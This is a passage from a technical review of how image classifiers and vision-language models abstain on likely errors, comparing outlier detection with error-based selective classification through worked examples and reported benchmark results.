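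Miller and colleagues tested seven detectors that accept a list of names, using COCO, a set of everyday scenes with 80 labelled categories. When they kept 95% of the correct detections, precision was between 6% and 22%. They also counted errors without setting a minimum score. The highest count was 1,485,600 on 4,952 images, which is exactly 300 per image, and three other detectors made 100 per image or very close to it. These four detectors evidently output as many boxes as they were allowed, however weak the evidence, so the highest count is less alarming than it looks.

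Giving a detector an "unknown" label can do little to help it report objects outside its list of classes. *NEST* (2026) traces what happened to 15,704 such objects. A detector with outputs for 20 known classes located 67.3% of them and gave each one it located the name of a known class. With an added "not known" output, it correctly labelled most of them as unknown. But the detector keeps only 100 detections per image, and it had assigned even higher "not known" probabilities to patches of background, which took the objects' places, so only 0.52% of the unlisted objects appeared in the final output. Ranking the same detections from lowest to highest "not known" probability raised this to 37.6%.

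*DualMem* (2026) examines the "unknown" detections from three detectors built to flag unfamiliar objects. Fewer than 10% of these detections matched a labelled object from a class outside the current list, and 46–71% seemed to be background. The true share of useful warnings may be higher, because the dataset labels only certain categories and a correct box around any other kind of object would not count.

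More recently, *OOVDet* (Su, Huang and Chen, 2026) defined the task of zero-shot out-of-vocabulary detection, in which a detector must name objects from listed classes, including some for which it had no training examples, and mark everything else as out of vocabulary. To train the detector without examples of the unlisted classes, Su and colleagues generate artificial text vectors that lie far from the usual descriptions of the listed classes. They also use image regions where the detector's predictions are uncertain as stand-ins for unknown objects.

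Their detector found 56% of the unlisted objects on a small test with five unlisted classes, and 28% on a harder one with 40. RegionCLIP, the model they started from, found 45% and 17%. The detector still missed nearly three-quarters of the unlisted objects in the harder test. Its result on the small test also depended heavily on one smoothing parameter, and changing that from 0.8 to 0.5 cut the share found from 56% to 8%.

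Another approach is to ask about each name separately. SAM 3, a model that outlines every instance of whatever a short phrase describes, works this way. *SAM 3 Sees More Than It Detects* (2026) evaluates a model based on SAM 3 on a benchmark that gives credit for answering "none" when the image doesn't show the named thing. Such a model doesn't have to label a fox as a dog. But if nobody asks about foxes, it may not report the fox at all, which is the other failure in *FindMeIfYouCan*. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) points out that every extra name is another query, so SAM 3 needs more computation as the list grows.

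### When the model can write any name

Larger vision-language models such as GPT-4o answer in text, so they have no fixed list of classes unless the prompt supplies one. Lin and colleagues built OODBench for these models. They reject categories as a basis for deciding what is unfamiliar, and instead count an object as out-of-distribution if it is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form or appearance, even if its class is common.

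To find such objects, they ran CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, on everyday and driving scenes in which people had already labelled the objects. A model flags an object if the object's class gets a low score or if another class scores higher. Taken literally, the second condition covers many objects, since only one class can score highest and most scenes contain objects from several classes. Objects that both models flag form the hard set.

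The benchmark then requires a yes-or-no answer about whether the image contains the object, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy was 92% on ordinary cases and 65% on the hard set, and Gemini's fell from 91% to 64%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73% but didn't help GPT-4o. Some decline was expected because Lin and colleagues selected objects that were difficult for other image-text models. The object's name is always in the question, so no class is missing. OODBench is therefore better evidence for Heng and Soh's position than for Miller and colleagues'.

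*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also classifies OODBench as a test of covariate shift. Its own benchmark, OODConceptBench, tests whether CLIP-style models really recognise almost everything. It pairs 30,752 images with 560 phrases for things such as fictional objects, culturally specific items and fine textures. A model counts as recognising a concept if the similarity between the image and the right phrase exceeds a threshold. Luo and colleagues set the threshold for each model so that only about 5% of unrelated background images would exceed it for any phrase.

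None of the 37 models recognised 80% of the pairs, and none reached 60% on a harder subset. Newer models weren't reliably better. The average for those released in 2025 was two points below the 2024 average on the full set and one point above it on the harder subset. Some of the failures come from changed appearance, since the benchmark includes odd viewpoints and images with misleading text. Luo and colleagues also chose the harder subset for its low similarity scores under one version of CLIP, which partly explains the lower results there.

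Even so, the findings weaken the assumption, which both sides tend to make, that adding a missing class to the list solves the problem. If the model doesn't connect the class's name with the picture, adding the name won't help much, because the model will still get the class wrong once it is listed.

A closer equivalent of Miller and colleagues' experiment for large models is a multiple-choice question with the right option removed. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) used pictures of birds, dogs, aircraft, cars and food. Each question came in two versions, one with class names in the answer options and one with descriptions only. When "none of the above" was the only correct choice, accuracy on the description-only version was between 3% and 33.5%. The models could have written that nothing matched,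 and the question listed that option, but they usually chose one of the wrong descriptions.

The wording of the prompt greatly affects how well models handle questions that have no valid answer. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) tested GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, on such questions about images, a broader category than questions with a missing class name. With a standard instruction about abstaining, GPT-5 handled 5% of them correctly and Claude 1%. A much stronger instruction raised these figures to 37% and 42%, but GPT-5's accuracy on the answerable questions fell from 68% to 62%.

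## The case for rejecting likely errors whatever their cause

The two positions so far disagree about which shift causes more trouble. On a third view, a selector has no need to tell them apart. An operator abstains to avoid wrong answers, and calling a fox a dog does the same harm whether "fox" was missing from the list or the model misread a dark picture. Liang and colleagues turned this view into a framework, which they call generalized selective classification. It covers three types of error:

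- Type A errors are mistakes on familiar inputs, drawn from the same distribution as the training data.
- Type B errors are mistakes on semantically shifted inputs, for which no answer can be right.
- Type C errors are mistakes on covariate-shifted inputs.

Liang and colleagues mix all three kinds of input in one test set and compute a single risk–coverage curve without distinguishing errors by cause.

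Researchers had usually treated these problems separately. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed MSP as a baseline for two separate tasks: predicting whether a classifier will get an input wrong, and whether the input comes from a different distribution. Much of the later work addressed only the second task, although its practical aim was close to that of the first. For example, *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) describes the purpose of OOD detection as filtering out inputs that the model can't handle properly.

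Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, objected that the usual tests don't match the aim of rejecting likely errors, because those tests check whether a method recovers an "outlier" label that doesn't depend on the classifier's answer. Suppose a classifier trained to tell apes from bears is shown a picture of a kind of ape that wasn't in its training data. People can argue about whether the picture is an outlier, but they can check whether the classifier answered "ape". The usual tests also reward a method for accepting a familiar picture that the classifier got wrong, since the picture is an inlier.

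### Why a perfect outlier detector is a poor selector

Here is an invented count of what a classifier might do with 1,000 inputs if it answered them all.

| Inputs | Number | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 600 | 540 | 60 |
| Changed appearance, class listed | 300 | 210 | 90 |
| Class missing from the list | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A detector that perfectly separated familiar inputs from the rest would leave the system 600 inputs to answer. The system would get 60 of them wrong, a selective risk of 10%. The detector would catch none of those 60 mistakes, and it would reject 210 inputs that the system would have answered correctly. A perfect detector that rejected only inputs from missing classes would leave 900 inputs and 150 mistakes, a risk of 16.7%.

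An ordinary selector that keeps three-quarters of the right answers and a quarter of the wrong ones would answer about 625 inputs with a risk of 10%, slightly better than the perfect outlier detector. Such a selector has an AUROC of roughly 83% for separating right from wrong answers, which is within the range that Miller and colleagues measured for CLIP-style models.

How well an outlier detector rejects errors depends on how many familiar and changed inputs the classifier gets wrong. If the classifier got nearly every familiar input right and nearly every changed one wrong, the outliers and the errors would be almost the same inputs, and the detector would be close to ideal.

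Liang and colleagues give a real example using EVA, the supervised classifier. They mixed the ImageNet validation images with ImageNet-O, whose classes are outside the label set, and compared the margin score with ViM, an OOD score based on how far an image's features lie from the main directions of variation in the training features. ViM separated the two datasets much better, with an AUROC of 94% against 77% for the margin. When each score's threshold was set to keep 95% of the ImageNet images, 28% of the ImageNet-O images were accepted with ViM and 82% with the margin.

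ViM did worse than the margin as a selector, because its selective risk rose as the threshold became stricter, while the margin's fell. This is partly because ImageNet-O supplies only about one image in 26, and EVA gets about 11% of the ordinary images wrong. Nearly three-quarters of all the mistakes were therefore on ImageNet's own classes, and the detection figures don't include those mistakes.

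Liang and colleagues also say that classifiers sometimes get outside images right, and give this as another reason not to reject them all. This is puzzling, because their own definition of a Type B error makes it impossible. It could happen in practice if an image labelled as an outside class also showed a listed object, but then the error would be in the label.

### The likelihood-ratio rule

If the aim is to reject errors, the next step is to work out the best possible score. Heng and Soh treat each decision as a test between two hypotheses, that the classifier's answer is right and that it is wrong. Let p_c(x) be the probability density of inputs among those the classifier gets right, and p_w(x) the density among those it gets wrong. A selector makes one kind of error when it rejects a right answer, which happens to a fraction α of them, and another when it accepts a wrong answer, which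 happens to a fraction β. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a statistical result from 1933, states that for any given α, the smallest β comes from accepting x when

p_c(x) / p_w(x) ≥ γ,

with the threshold γ chosen to give that α. In other words, the selector should first accept the inputs that bring in the most right answers for each wrong one.

The lemma holds α fixed, whereas a risk–coverage curve compares selectors at the same coverage, but the likelihood-ratio rule is optimal in both cases. At equal coverage, a selector with lower risk than the likelihood-ratio rule would accept fewer wrong answers and more right ones. Both its α and its β would then be lower, which contradicts the lemma.

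As an example, suppose a selector can tell only whether a picture is clear or blurred, and that the classifier has answered 600 pictures.

| Pictures | Right | Wrong | p_c | p_w | p_c / p_w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 380 | 20 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 2.92 |
| Blurred | 140 | 60 | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.36 |

The rule accepts the clear pictures first. Among the blurred ones, it can't separate the 60 mistakes from the 140 right answers, because the selector has no information that distinguishes them. Even the best achievable selector can therefore have an NAURC well above 0, since NAURC compares it with a perfect ranking that uses the true labels.

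Rabanser and Papernot's ranking error separates the two problems. It compares the model's accuracy on the inputs a selector accepts with its accuracy on the equally large group it is most likely to classify correctly. If the selector must accept 200 pictures, the best choice is the clear ones, with an expected accuracy of 95%. If it chose the blurred ones instead, the expected accuracy would be 70% and the ranking error 25 points.

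Granese, Romanelli and colleagues (2021) derived the central rule of Heng and Soh's framework earlier, in *DOCTOR*. Their "most powerful discriminator" between right and wrong answers is a threshold on the inverse of Heng and Soh's ratio, and they also applied it to both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They showed that α + β can never be less than 1 minus the total variation distance between p_c and p_w, a measure of how little the two densities overlap. In the table that distance is 0.48, so the minimum is 0.52, which the selector reaches by accepting the clear pictures and rejecting the rest. Heng and Soh, who present their framework as the first to define optimal selective classification through the Neyman–Pearson lemma, mainly add an analysis of existing scores in these terms and new scores that estimate the two densities separately.

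### When softmax scores give the best order

Write a for the classifier's accuracy at full coverage and q(x) for the probability that its answer to x is right. Bayes' rule gives

q(x) = a · p_c(x) / [a · p_c(x) + (1 − a) · p_w(x)],

and dividing q(x) by 1 − q(x) gives the odds of a right answer:

q(x) / [1 − q(x)] = [a / (1 − a)] · [p_c(x) / p_w(x)].

The first factor, a / (1 − a), is the same for every input, so ranking inputs by q(x) gives the same order as ranking them by the likelihood ratio. For the 600 pictures, this factor is 520/80, or 6.5. Multiplying it by 2.92, the likelihood ratio for clear pictures, gives 19, which is the ratio of right to wrong answers on those pictures (380 to 20).

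MSP is therefore optimal if it equals q(x) for every input. This also links the ratio to Chow's rule from 1970. If abstaining is one-fifth as bad as a mistake, the system should answer whenever q(x) is above 0.8.

Heng and Soh's proof requires the probability to be correct for each input separately. This is stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires only that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. If a classifier is 70% accurate, a score of 0.7 for every image would meet the ordinary requirement but would be useless for deciding which images to reject.

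MSP can't meet this condition when the true class is missing. The answer is certain to be wrong, so q(x) is 0, but with K labels the largest softmax probability is at least 1/K, and in the earlier fox example it was 0.999. Optimality requires only that the scores rank images in the right order, so MSP could still be optimal if every missing-class image scored below all the others. Miller and colleagues' experiment rules that out for the models they tested, since about two-thirds of the missing-class images passed the threshold.

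Changes in appearance can break the condition too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested models for satellite images under shifts including cloud and motion blur. Confidence tracked correctness on clean images, but under the shifts the models made confident errors, which abstaining on low-confidence answers no longer removed.

The margin score needs a further condition. Let p₁ and p₂ be the two largest softmax probabilities and L the total probability of all the other labels. The margin equals log(p₁/p₂), which we can rewrite as

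margin = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] + log(1 + L/p₂).

If the softmax is correct, the first term is the log-odds of a right answer. With two labels, L is 0, so the margin equals the log-odds. With more labels, the second term is close to 0 if L is much smaller than p₂, and the margin then gives approximately the best order.

Heng and Soh defend this condition by pointing to the high top-5 accuracy of modern classifiers, but the fact that the right label is usually among the five most probable is weak support. Suppose a classifier gives "fox" a probability of 0.5 and each of five similar animals 0.1. If these probabilities are correct, the right label is in the top five 90% of the time, yet L is four times p₂. The margin is log 5, or 1.61. If the classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for another picture, the margin is only 0.41. Ranking by margin puts the first answer well above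 the second, although the first is less likely to be right.

Near-synonymous names make such cases more likely. If m competitors share the remaining probability equally, the second term is log m, which can change the order only if m varies between pictures. For example, a list might have fifteen names for similar small dogs and one close competitor for "bus". A picture of a dog could then get a margin up to 2.7 points higher than a picture of a bus with the same probability of a right answer.

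Synonyms of the right name have the opposite effect. If both "sofa" and "couch" are on the list, the model may split its probability between them even when the picture is clear, which pushes the margin towards zero. Abstaining then makes sense only if the operator would count "couch" as a mistake. The condition on L therefore becomes harder to rely on as more overlapping names are added, though a long list of very different things needn't cause this problem.

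### Rescaling the logits

Another reason Liang and colleagues prefer the margin is that rescaling the logits can reorder the MSP scores but not the margins. The table gives an example with two invented images and a list of five names.

| | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | 10, 8, 0, 0, 0 | 10, 7, 7, 7, 7 |
| MSP | 0.881 | 0.834 |
| MSP after doubling the logits | 0.982 | 0.990 |
| Margin | 2 | 3 |
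| Margin after doubling the logits | 4 | 6 |

MSP equals 1 divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ − z₁) over all the labels, where z₁ is the largest logit. Image B has four competitors three points behind, and together they take more probability than the single competitor two points behind in image A. Doubling the logits widens those gaps to six and four. The exponential terms shrink more for the larger gaps, so A's one competitor now takes more probability than B's four combined. Scaling leaves the order of the margins unchanged, and Liang and colleagues prove that the order of the MSP scores approaches it as the scale increases.

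With three or more labels, temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant, can reorder the MSP scores, while an adjustment that only relabels the final scores, such as changing every 0.9 to 0.7, can't. Rabanser and Papernot conclude that such relabeling does little for a selector. In their experiments, temperature scaling also improved calibration but not the ranking.

A score can rank images in the same order at every scale and still rank them wrongly. If the original softmax probabilities in the table are correct, image A should rank first, but the margin ranks it second at every scale. There is reason to prefer the scale at which the probabilities are correct, although Liang and colleagues argue that no scale should be preferred.

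Their own toy example shows this. It has four classes of points in a plane, centred on the corners of a square at (±0.71, ±0.71), with a variance of 0.15 in each direction. They multiplied the logits by 0.1, 1, 2 and 4 and got a different risk–coverage curve for MSP each time. For such data, the softmax gives the true class probabilities when the multiplier is 1/0.15, or about 6.7. At (0.1, 0.1), near the centre, the classifier's answer is right with probability 0.52, because all four classes are plausible. At (1, 0.09), near the boundary between two classes, it is right with probability 0.70. The margin nevertheless ranks the first point slightly higher.

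Liang and colleagues also argue for the margin on the grounds that it rejects the points closest to the boundaries between classes, so the points it accepts can move a little without changing class. When they randomly displaced every test point by up to 0.5 in each coordinate, the margin still did better than the softmax scores. With displacements of up to 2, it lost its advantage at high coverage, but the classifier then performed so poorly that they doubt anyone would deploy it.

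The scale of the logits matters in practice for CLIP, whose logits include a learned constant factor. Heng and Soh describe their CLIP logits as dot products of image and text vectors and don't mention the constant. When logits are very close together, MSP ranks images almost exactly by the largest logit minus the average logit. On ordinary ImageNet images, MSP and the maximum logit have identical published AURCs, as one would expect if Heng and Soh left out the constant. If they did, their CLIP results understate what MSP could do at a better scale.

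Jaeger and colleagues found that very large logits also create ties, because computers round many high softmax probabilities to exactly 1. With a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MSP's AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 86% with standard 32-bit numbers and 95% with 64-bit numbers. The margin avoids these ties because it doesn't use the softmax.

### Distances to right and wrong answers

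Some scores avoid the logits and use the feature vector z that the network computes for an image. The Mahalanobis score needs the average feature vector μᵢ of each class in the training data, and a covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, that records how much the features vary in each direction. The score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class average:

−minᵢ (z − μᵢ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μᵢ).

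The matrix Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the features vary widely. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the squared distance where the variance is 4, but 16 where the variance is 0.25. The nearest-neighbour score (KNN) is simpler: it is minus the distance from z to the k-th closest training image, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the classes.

Both scores measure how unusual an image is, so they share the weakness of an outlier detector. A picture of a terrier can lie close to hundreds of training images in a region where the classifier constantly confuses two breeds. Heng and Soh therefore split the training images by whether the classifier gets them right. Their first score, Δ-MDS, works as follows:

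1. Run the classifier on a labelled training set and compare each answer with the true label.
2. For each true class, separate the features of the images classified correctly from those of the images classified wrongly.
3. Compute an average for each of these groups, one covariance matrix for all the right answers and another for all the wrong answers.
4. For a new image, find the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest right-answer average, D_c², and to the nearest wrong-answer average, D_w². The score is D_w² − D_c².

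A high score means that the image lies closer to past successes than to past failures. The theory assumes that the features of right answers follow one Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in many dimensions) and those of wrong answers follow another. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance plus a constant, so D_w² − D_c² equals 2 log(p_c/p_w) plus a constant. Under this assumption, the score therefore ranks images in the optimal order.

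The proof covers a simplified version of the method. With 1,000 classes, p_c and p_w are each a mixture of up to 1,000 Gaussians. Step 4 keeps only the nearest Gaussian in each mixture and ignores how many images each class contributed. This shortcut is reasonable when one class is much closer than the others, but the guarantee no longer holds.

The second score, Δ-KNN, pools the classes and makes no Gaussian assumption. Let r_c be the distance from the new image to its k-th nearest neighbour among the N_c right answers, and r_w the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the N_w wrong ones. The score is log r_w − log r_c. It comes from a standard way of estimating density, which divides the fraction of points inside a ball by the ball's volume. In d dimensions the volume is proportional to the radius to the power d, so the estimated log-ratio is

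log(p_c/p_w) ≈ d · (log r_w − log r_c) + log(N_w/N_c).

The last term is the same for every image, so it doesn't affect the order. The estimate becomes exact as k grows without limit while k/N_c and k/N_w shrink to zero. Heng and Soh admit that this condition may be hard to satisfy with finite data. In practice, they average the log-distances to the k nearest neighbours and recommend a k between 25 and 50.

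Both methods need enough mistakes for training. Granese and colleagues had warned that a well-trained classifier makes too few errors to train a good discriminator. This is less of a problem for CLIP, because it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. At the 15.7% error rate implied by Heng and Soh's results, 1.28 million training images would yield about 200,000 mistakes. A supervised classifier has already been trained on the correct labels for these images, so it makes fewer mistakes on them, and those mistakes may differ from the ones it makes on new images.

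Δ-MDS also needs enough images in each class. When Heng and Soh combined it with the margin for DFN CLIP, the NAURC was 0.197 with all of ImageNet's labelled images but 0.638 with 1% of them, about 13 per class. Δ-KNN was far less sensitive to the number of images. Combined with the margin, it scored 0.229 with 1% of the images. With 0.1% it scored 0.245, practically the same as the margin alone.

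These combinations simply add the scores:

s(x) = Δ-score(x) + λ · margin(x).

The constant λ balances the magnitudes of the two scores, and Heng and Soh use values from 0.05 to 10,000. They prove that the sum is optimal if the true densities have a particular product form, which roughly means that the evidence from the features and the evidence from the logits must combine by multiplication. But if both scores were optimal, they would rank every input in the same order, and adding them would not change that order. Heng and Soh get better results from the combination, so at least one of the scores must fall short of the optimum, which is a good practical reason for combining them.

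### What the training data leave out

Heng and Soh point out that p_c and p_w cover every input the classifier gets right or wrong, familiar or shifted, so the rule needs no separate treatment of each shift. This is true of the definitions, but the estimates come from labelled training images, which include no examples of the missing classes and few or none of the changed appearances that the system may meet later.

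Suppose 200 clear pictures of foxes are added to the 600 pictures in the earlier example. "Fox" isn't on the list, and the classifier labels every fox a dog. The clear pictures now include 380 right answers and 220 wrong ones, so only 63% of the answers are right, compared with 70% for the blurred pictures. The best selector would therefore accept the blurred pictures first. With 142 foxes or fewer, it would still accept the clear pictures first. The operator couldn't learn which case applies from extra training data of the original kind, however much there was.

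Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, write the inputs at deployment as a mixture of familiar ones and ones from outside the label set. Let u again be the share of missing-class inputs, r(x) the probability of an ordinary mistake, and g(x) the density of missing-class inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. It follows from their mixture that

q(x) = [1 − r(x)] / [1 + g(x) · u/(1 − u)].

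For the clear pictures, r is 0.05, g is 1.5 and u is 0.25, which gives 0.63 as before. Labelled training data can provide an estimate of r but no information about g or u.

Franc and colleagues prove that this obstacle is general. No method that learns only from familiar data is guaranteed to get close to the best selector for every possible distribution of outside inputs. A method can still work well on particular missing classes. The Δ scores did well in Heng and Soh's tests with such classes, but their optimality theorems don't guarantee that result.

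The Δ scores can also go wrong because they use only relative distances. Suppose, in one dimension, that right answers centre on 0 and wrong answers on 2, both with a variance of 1. A typical right answer at 0 has a Δ-MDS score of 4 − 0 = 4. An image at −5, far from all the training data, scores 49 − 25 = 24, so the selector would accept it first. If the wrong answers instead have a variance of 4, the distant image scores −12.75 and the typical one scores 1, which is the order an operator would want. How the selector treats an unfamiliar image therefore depends on how the classifier's past mistakes are distributed. The plain Mahalanobis score always ranks the distant image lower.

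Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* that a single score can hardly accept correct answers while rejecting both ordinary mistakes and outliers. That may well be true of the available scores. In principle, though, ranking inputs by the true q(x) would do at least as well as any rule with two thresholds, because q(x) already accounts for both kinds of error.

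Getting closer to that ideal requires information from the deployed system. This information is easier to collect because the likelihood-ratio rule uses only two categories. People checking a sample of answers can mark each one right or wrong without deciding which kind of shift was responsible. In the fox example, someone who checked 100 of the clear pictures would find about 37 wrong answers, compared with the five expected from the training data.

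## The case for treating the two shifts separately

Marking answers right or wrong can improve a selector, but it doesn't show the operator how to prevent the next mistake. Suppose a wildlife camera's system abstains on a fox because "fox" isn't on its list of labels, and on a badger, which is on the list, because the lens is dirty. Abstaining makes sense both times, but someone should then add "fox" to the list and clean the lens, and neither repair fixes the other problem. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* similarly argues that the right response to an unusual input may be to discard it, clean it up or retrain the model, depending on the cause.

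In the earlier made-up example of 1,000 inputs, the classifier got 210 of 300 changed pictures right, and 100 inputs belonged to missing classes. If better images raised accuracy on the changed pictures to 90%, the same as on familiar ones, the system would get 60 more answers right. Adding the missing classes to the label set would gain 100 right answers if the model recognised all the inputs from those classes, but only 30 if it recognised 30% of them. You can't tell which fix is better from the overall error rate of 25%.

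The cause also matters before any repair. Abstaining is always right for the missing classes, but abstaining on the changed pictures would discard those 210 right answers. In theory, the single likelihood-ratio rule handles both cases without distinguishing them. The practical argument for separating them is that the evidence for each comes from different places and the two kinds of mistake may do different amounts of harm.

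### Adding a second kind of evidence

Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, combine selective classification with the detection of missing classes. They leave covariate shift aside, because valid answers are still possible there. Their method, SIRC, starts from a score S₁ that is good at catching ordinary mistakes, such as MSP, and adjusts it using a score S₂ that carries other information about how unfamiliar an image is:

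C = −(S₁ᵐᵃˣ − S₁) · [1 + exp(−b(S₂ − a))].

S₁ᵐᵃˣ is the highest possible value of S₁, which is 1 for MSP, so the first factor measures how far the classifier falls short of full confidence. The second factor is a penalty that stays close to 1 while S₂ is high and grows exponentially as S₂ falls. The constant *a* sets how low S₂ must fall before the penalty becomes significant, and *b* sets how sharply the penalty grows. Xia and Bouganis set *a* to three standard deviations below the average S₂ of familiar images, and *b* to 1 divided by the standard deviation.

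For an image with an average S₂, the penalty factor is 1.05, so SIRC ranks such images almost exactly as S₁ does. An MSP of 0.9 then gives C = −0.105. If S₂ is six standard deviations below average, the factor is 21, and even an MSP of 0.95 gives C = −1.05.

One choice for S₂ is the Residual score, which falls as more of an image's feature vector lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. The table shows results for a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with each threshold set to keep 95% of the right answers. The last column is an average over nine outside datasets.

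| Score | Ordinary mistakes accepted | Missing-class images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| Energy | 70% | 35% |
| ViM | 78% | 38% |
| SIRC (MSP with Residual) | 52% | 35% |

Energy and ViM reject more of the missing-class images than MSP does, but they also accept many more misclassified images from known classes. SIRC rejects more missing-class images than MSP without this drawback, and a poor S₂ does it little harm. On frames from colonoscopy videos, Residual alone did worse than chance, but combining it with MSP as S₂ raised the share of these frames accepted by less than one percentage point.

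SIRC's weakness is that it multiplies its two terms, so if MSP is exactly 1, C is 0, the highest possible score, however strange the image's features are. In the earlier fox example, "dog" had an MSP of 0.999 once "fox" was removed from the label set. SIRC would rank the fox below a familiar image with an MSP of 0.9 and an average S₂ only if the fox's S₂ were more than 7.6 standard deviations below average.

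### Different costs for different mistakes

The harm from a wrong answer can depend on what caused it, but the argument for ignoring causes relies on the harm being the same. Suppose a mushroom-identification app lists only edible species. Confusing two listed species might spoil a recipe, but giving an edible name to an unlisted species could kill someone.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, allow for such differences. They write P_in for probabilities among familiar inputs and P_out for probabilities among inputs from outside the training distribution, which here means missing classes. The system should minimise

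(1 − c_in − c_out) · P_in(answered and wrong) + c_in · P_in(rejected) + c_out · P_out(answered).

Here c_in is the cost of rejecting familiar inputs and c_out the cost of answering missing-class ones. The remaining weight falls on ordinary mistakes. As before, let r(x) be the probability of an ordinary mistake, and g(x) the density of missing-class inputs at x divided by the density of familiar ones. The best rule is to reject x when

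(1 − c_in − c_out) · r(x) + c_out · g(x) > c_in.

The left side is the expected loss from answering and the right side is the loss from rejecting, both divided by the density of familiar inputs at x. Setting c_out to zero gives Chow's rule. If c_in and c_out add up to 1, misclassifying familiar inputs carries no weight, and the rule becomes pure OOD detection.

Suppose a picture of a mushroom has r = 0.1 and g = 0.5.

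| Unlisted species are | c_in | c_out | Cost of answering | Cost of rejecting | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mostly harmless | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.2 | answer |
| often poisonous | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.28 | 0.2 | reject |

Listing the poisonous species would let the app's operator set a separate penalty for mistakes about each one, but those mistakes would be just as harmful. A critic can therefore object that the danger comes from the poison, not the list. The list still matters because the operator can set only a single penalty for all the species nobody thought to list.

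Maximum softmax probability (MSP) can't substitute for g(x). Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of an input for which all the listed classes are equally likely. With ten listed classes, the MSP is 0.1 whether the chance that the input belongs to a missing class is 5% or 95%.

The operator has to plug existing scores into the rule, such as MSP for 1 − r(x) and an OOD score for 1/g(x). This version adds the two kinds of evidence, whereas SIRC multiplies them, so strong evidence of a missing class can outweigh an MSP of 1. Narasimhan and colleagues compared the two rules on ImageNet. Outside images made up half the test set, and accepting one counted three times as much as an ordinary mistake. With Residual as the OOD score, the additive rule beat SIRC on five of eight outside datasets. With an OOD score based on the size of the feature vector, it lost to both SIRC and plain MSP on all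 eight. The additive rule is better supported by theory, but SIRC is safer when the OOD score is poor.

### How common the missing classes are

Separate costs also require the operator to know how often missing classes turn up. The objective above hides this, because P_in and P_out are rates within each group. Suppose instead that an ordinary mistake costs 1, rejecting a listed-class input costs A, and answering a missing-class input costs M. If u is the share of missing-class inputs, the rule is to reject when

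r(x) + M · g(x) · u/(1 − u) > A.

For the same mushroom, with M = 10 and A = 0.3, the left side is 0.15 if unlisted species make up 1% of the pictures and 0.36 if they make up 5%. The decision changes at just under 4%, and few operators could estimate u that closely. Xia and Bouganis acknowledge that practitioners can choose the relative costs but will probably know very little about the mix.

This objection is serious, but it also applies to the single likelihood-ratio rule, because the probability of a right answer depends on u. Heng and Soh's method still needs u, but doesn't make it explicit.

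Narasimhan and colleagues estimate u from unlabelled inputs collected during deployment. They train a model to distinguish these from the familiar training inputs, which gives an estimate of the ratio of the deployment density to the training density. That ratio equals (1 − u) + u · g(x). For inputs that are certain to be familiar, g is zero and the ratio is 1 − u. If the ratio averages 0.8 on such inputs, u is 0.2, and a picture with a ratio of 2.3 has g = (2.3 − 0.8)/0.2 = 7.5. Franc and colleagues' method, POSCOD, also learns from familiar data and an unlabelled mixture.

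The unlabelled sample has to resemble the data the model will meet later. In tests on CIFAR-100, the version trained this way had the lowest weighted risk on five of seven outside datasets when its sample included images from the dataset used in the test, even though these made up only 10% of the sample. When the outside images came from a different collection, it was best in only three of ten comparisons, even though they made up 90% of the sample.

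Covariate shift causes a further problem. The mixture has only two groups, familiar inputs and missing classes, so it has no group for listed classes seen in new conditions. A picture of a listed badger in fog can get a high g(x) merely because the training pictures had no fog. The rule would then reject it as a missing class, even when the classifier labels it correctly.

### Accepting familiar classes in a new form

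"Full-spectrum" OOD detection includes images of familiar classes whose appearance has changed, such as a badger in fog. Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, objected that earlier tests either left out such images or counted them as outliers, although classifiers are supposed to cope with them. In their version, a detector should flag unseen classes and accept familiar ones in any form.

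One of their benchmarks simulates a system that diagnoses COVID-19 from chest X-rays. The training images come from a single Spanish image bank. The detector should accept chest X-rays from two other sources and flag bone X-rays, CT scans and pictures of everyday objects.

Yang and colleagues use a score called SEM, log p(x) − log p(x_n), to ignore style. Here p(x) is the estimated density of the network's final features, which reflect both content and style, and p(x_n) is the density of simple statistics from its first layer, which mostly reflect style. If content and style are independent, the subtraction leaves only content. They often aren't independent, since polar bears, for example, mostly appear against snow.

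Full-spectrum detection has a different aim from rejecting the classifier's errors. The detector should accept a blurred photo of a dog even if the classifier labels it a cat. In the COVID-19 benchmark, all the chest X-rays from the two other sources show infected patients. The classifier could label every one of them healthy, and the detector could still get a perfect score.

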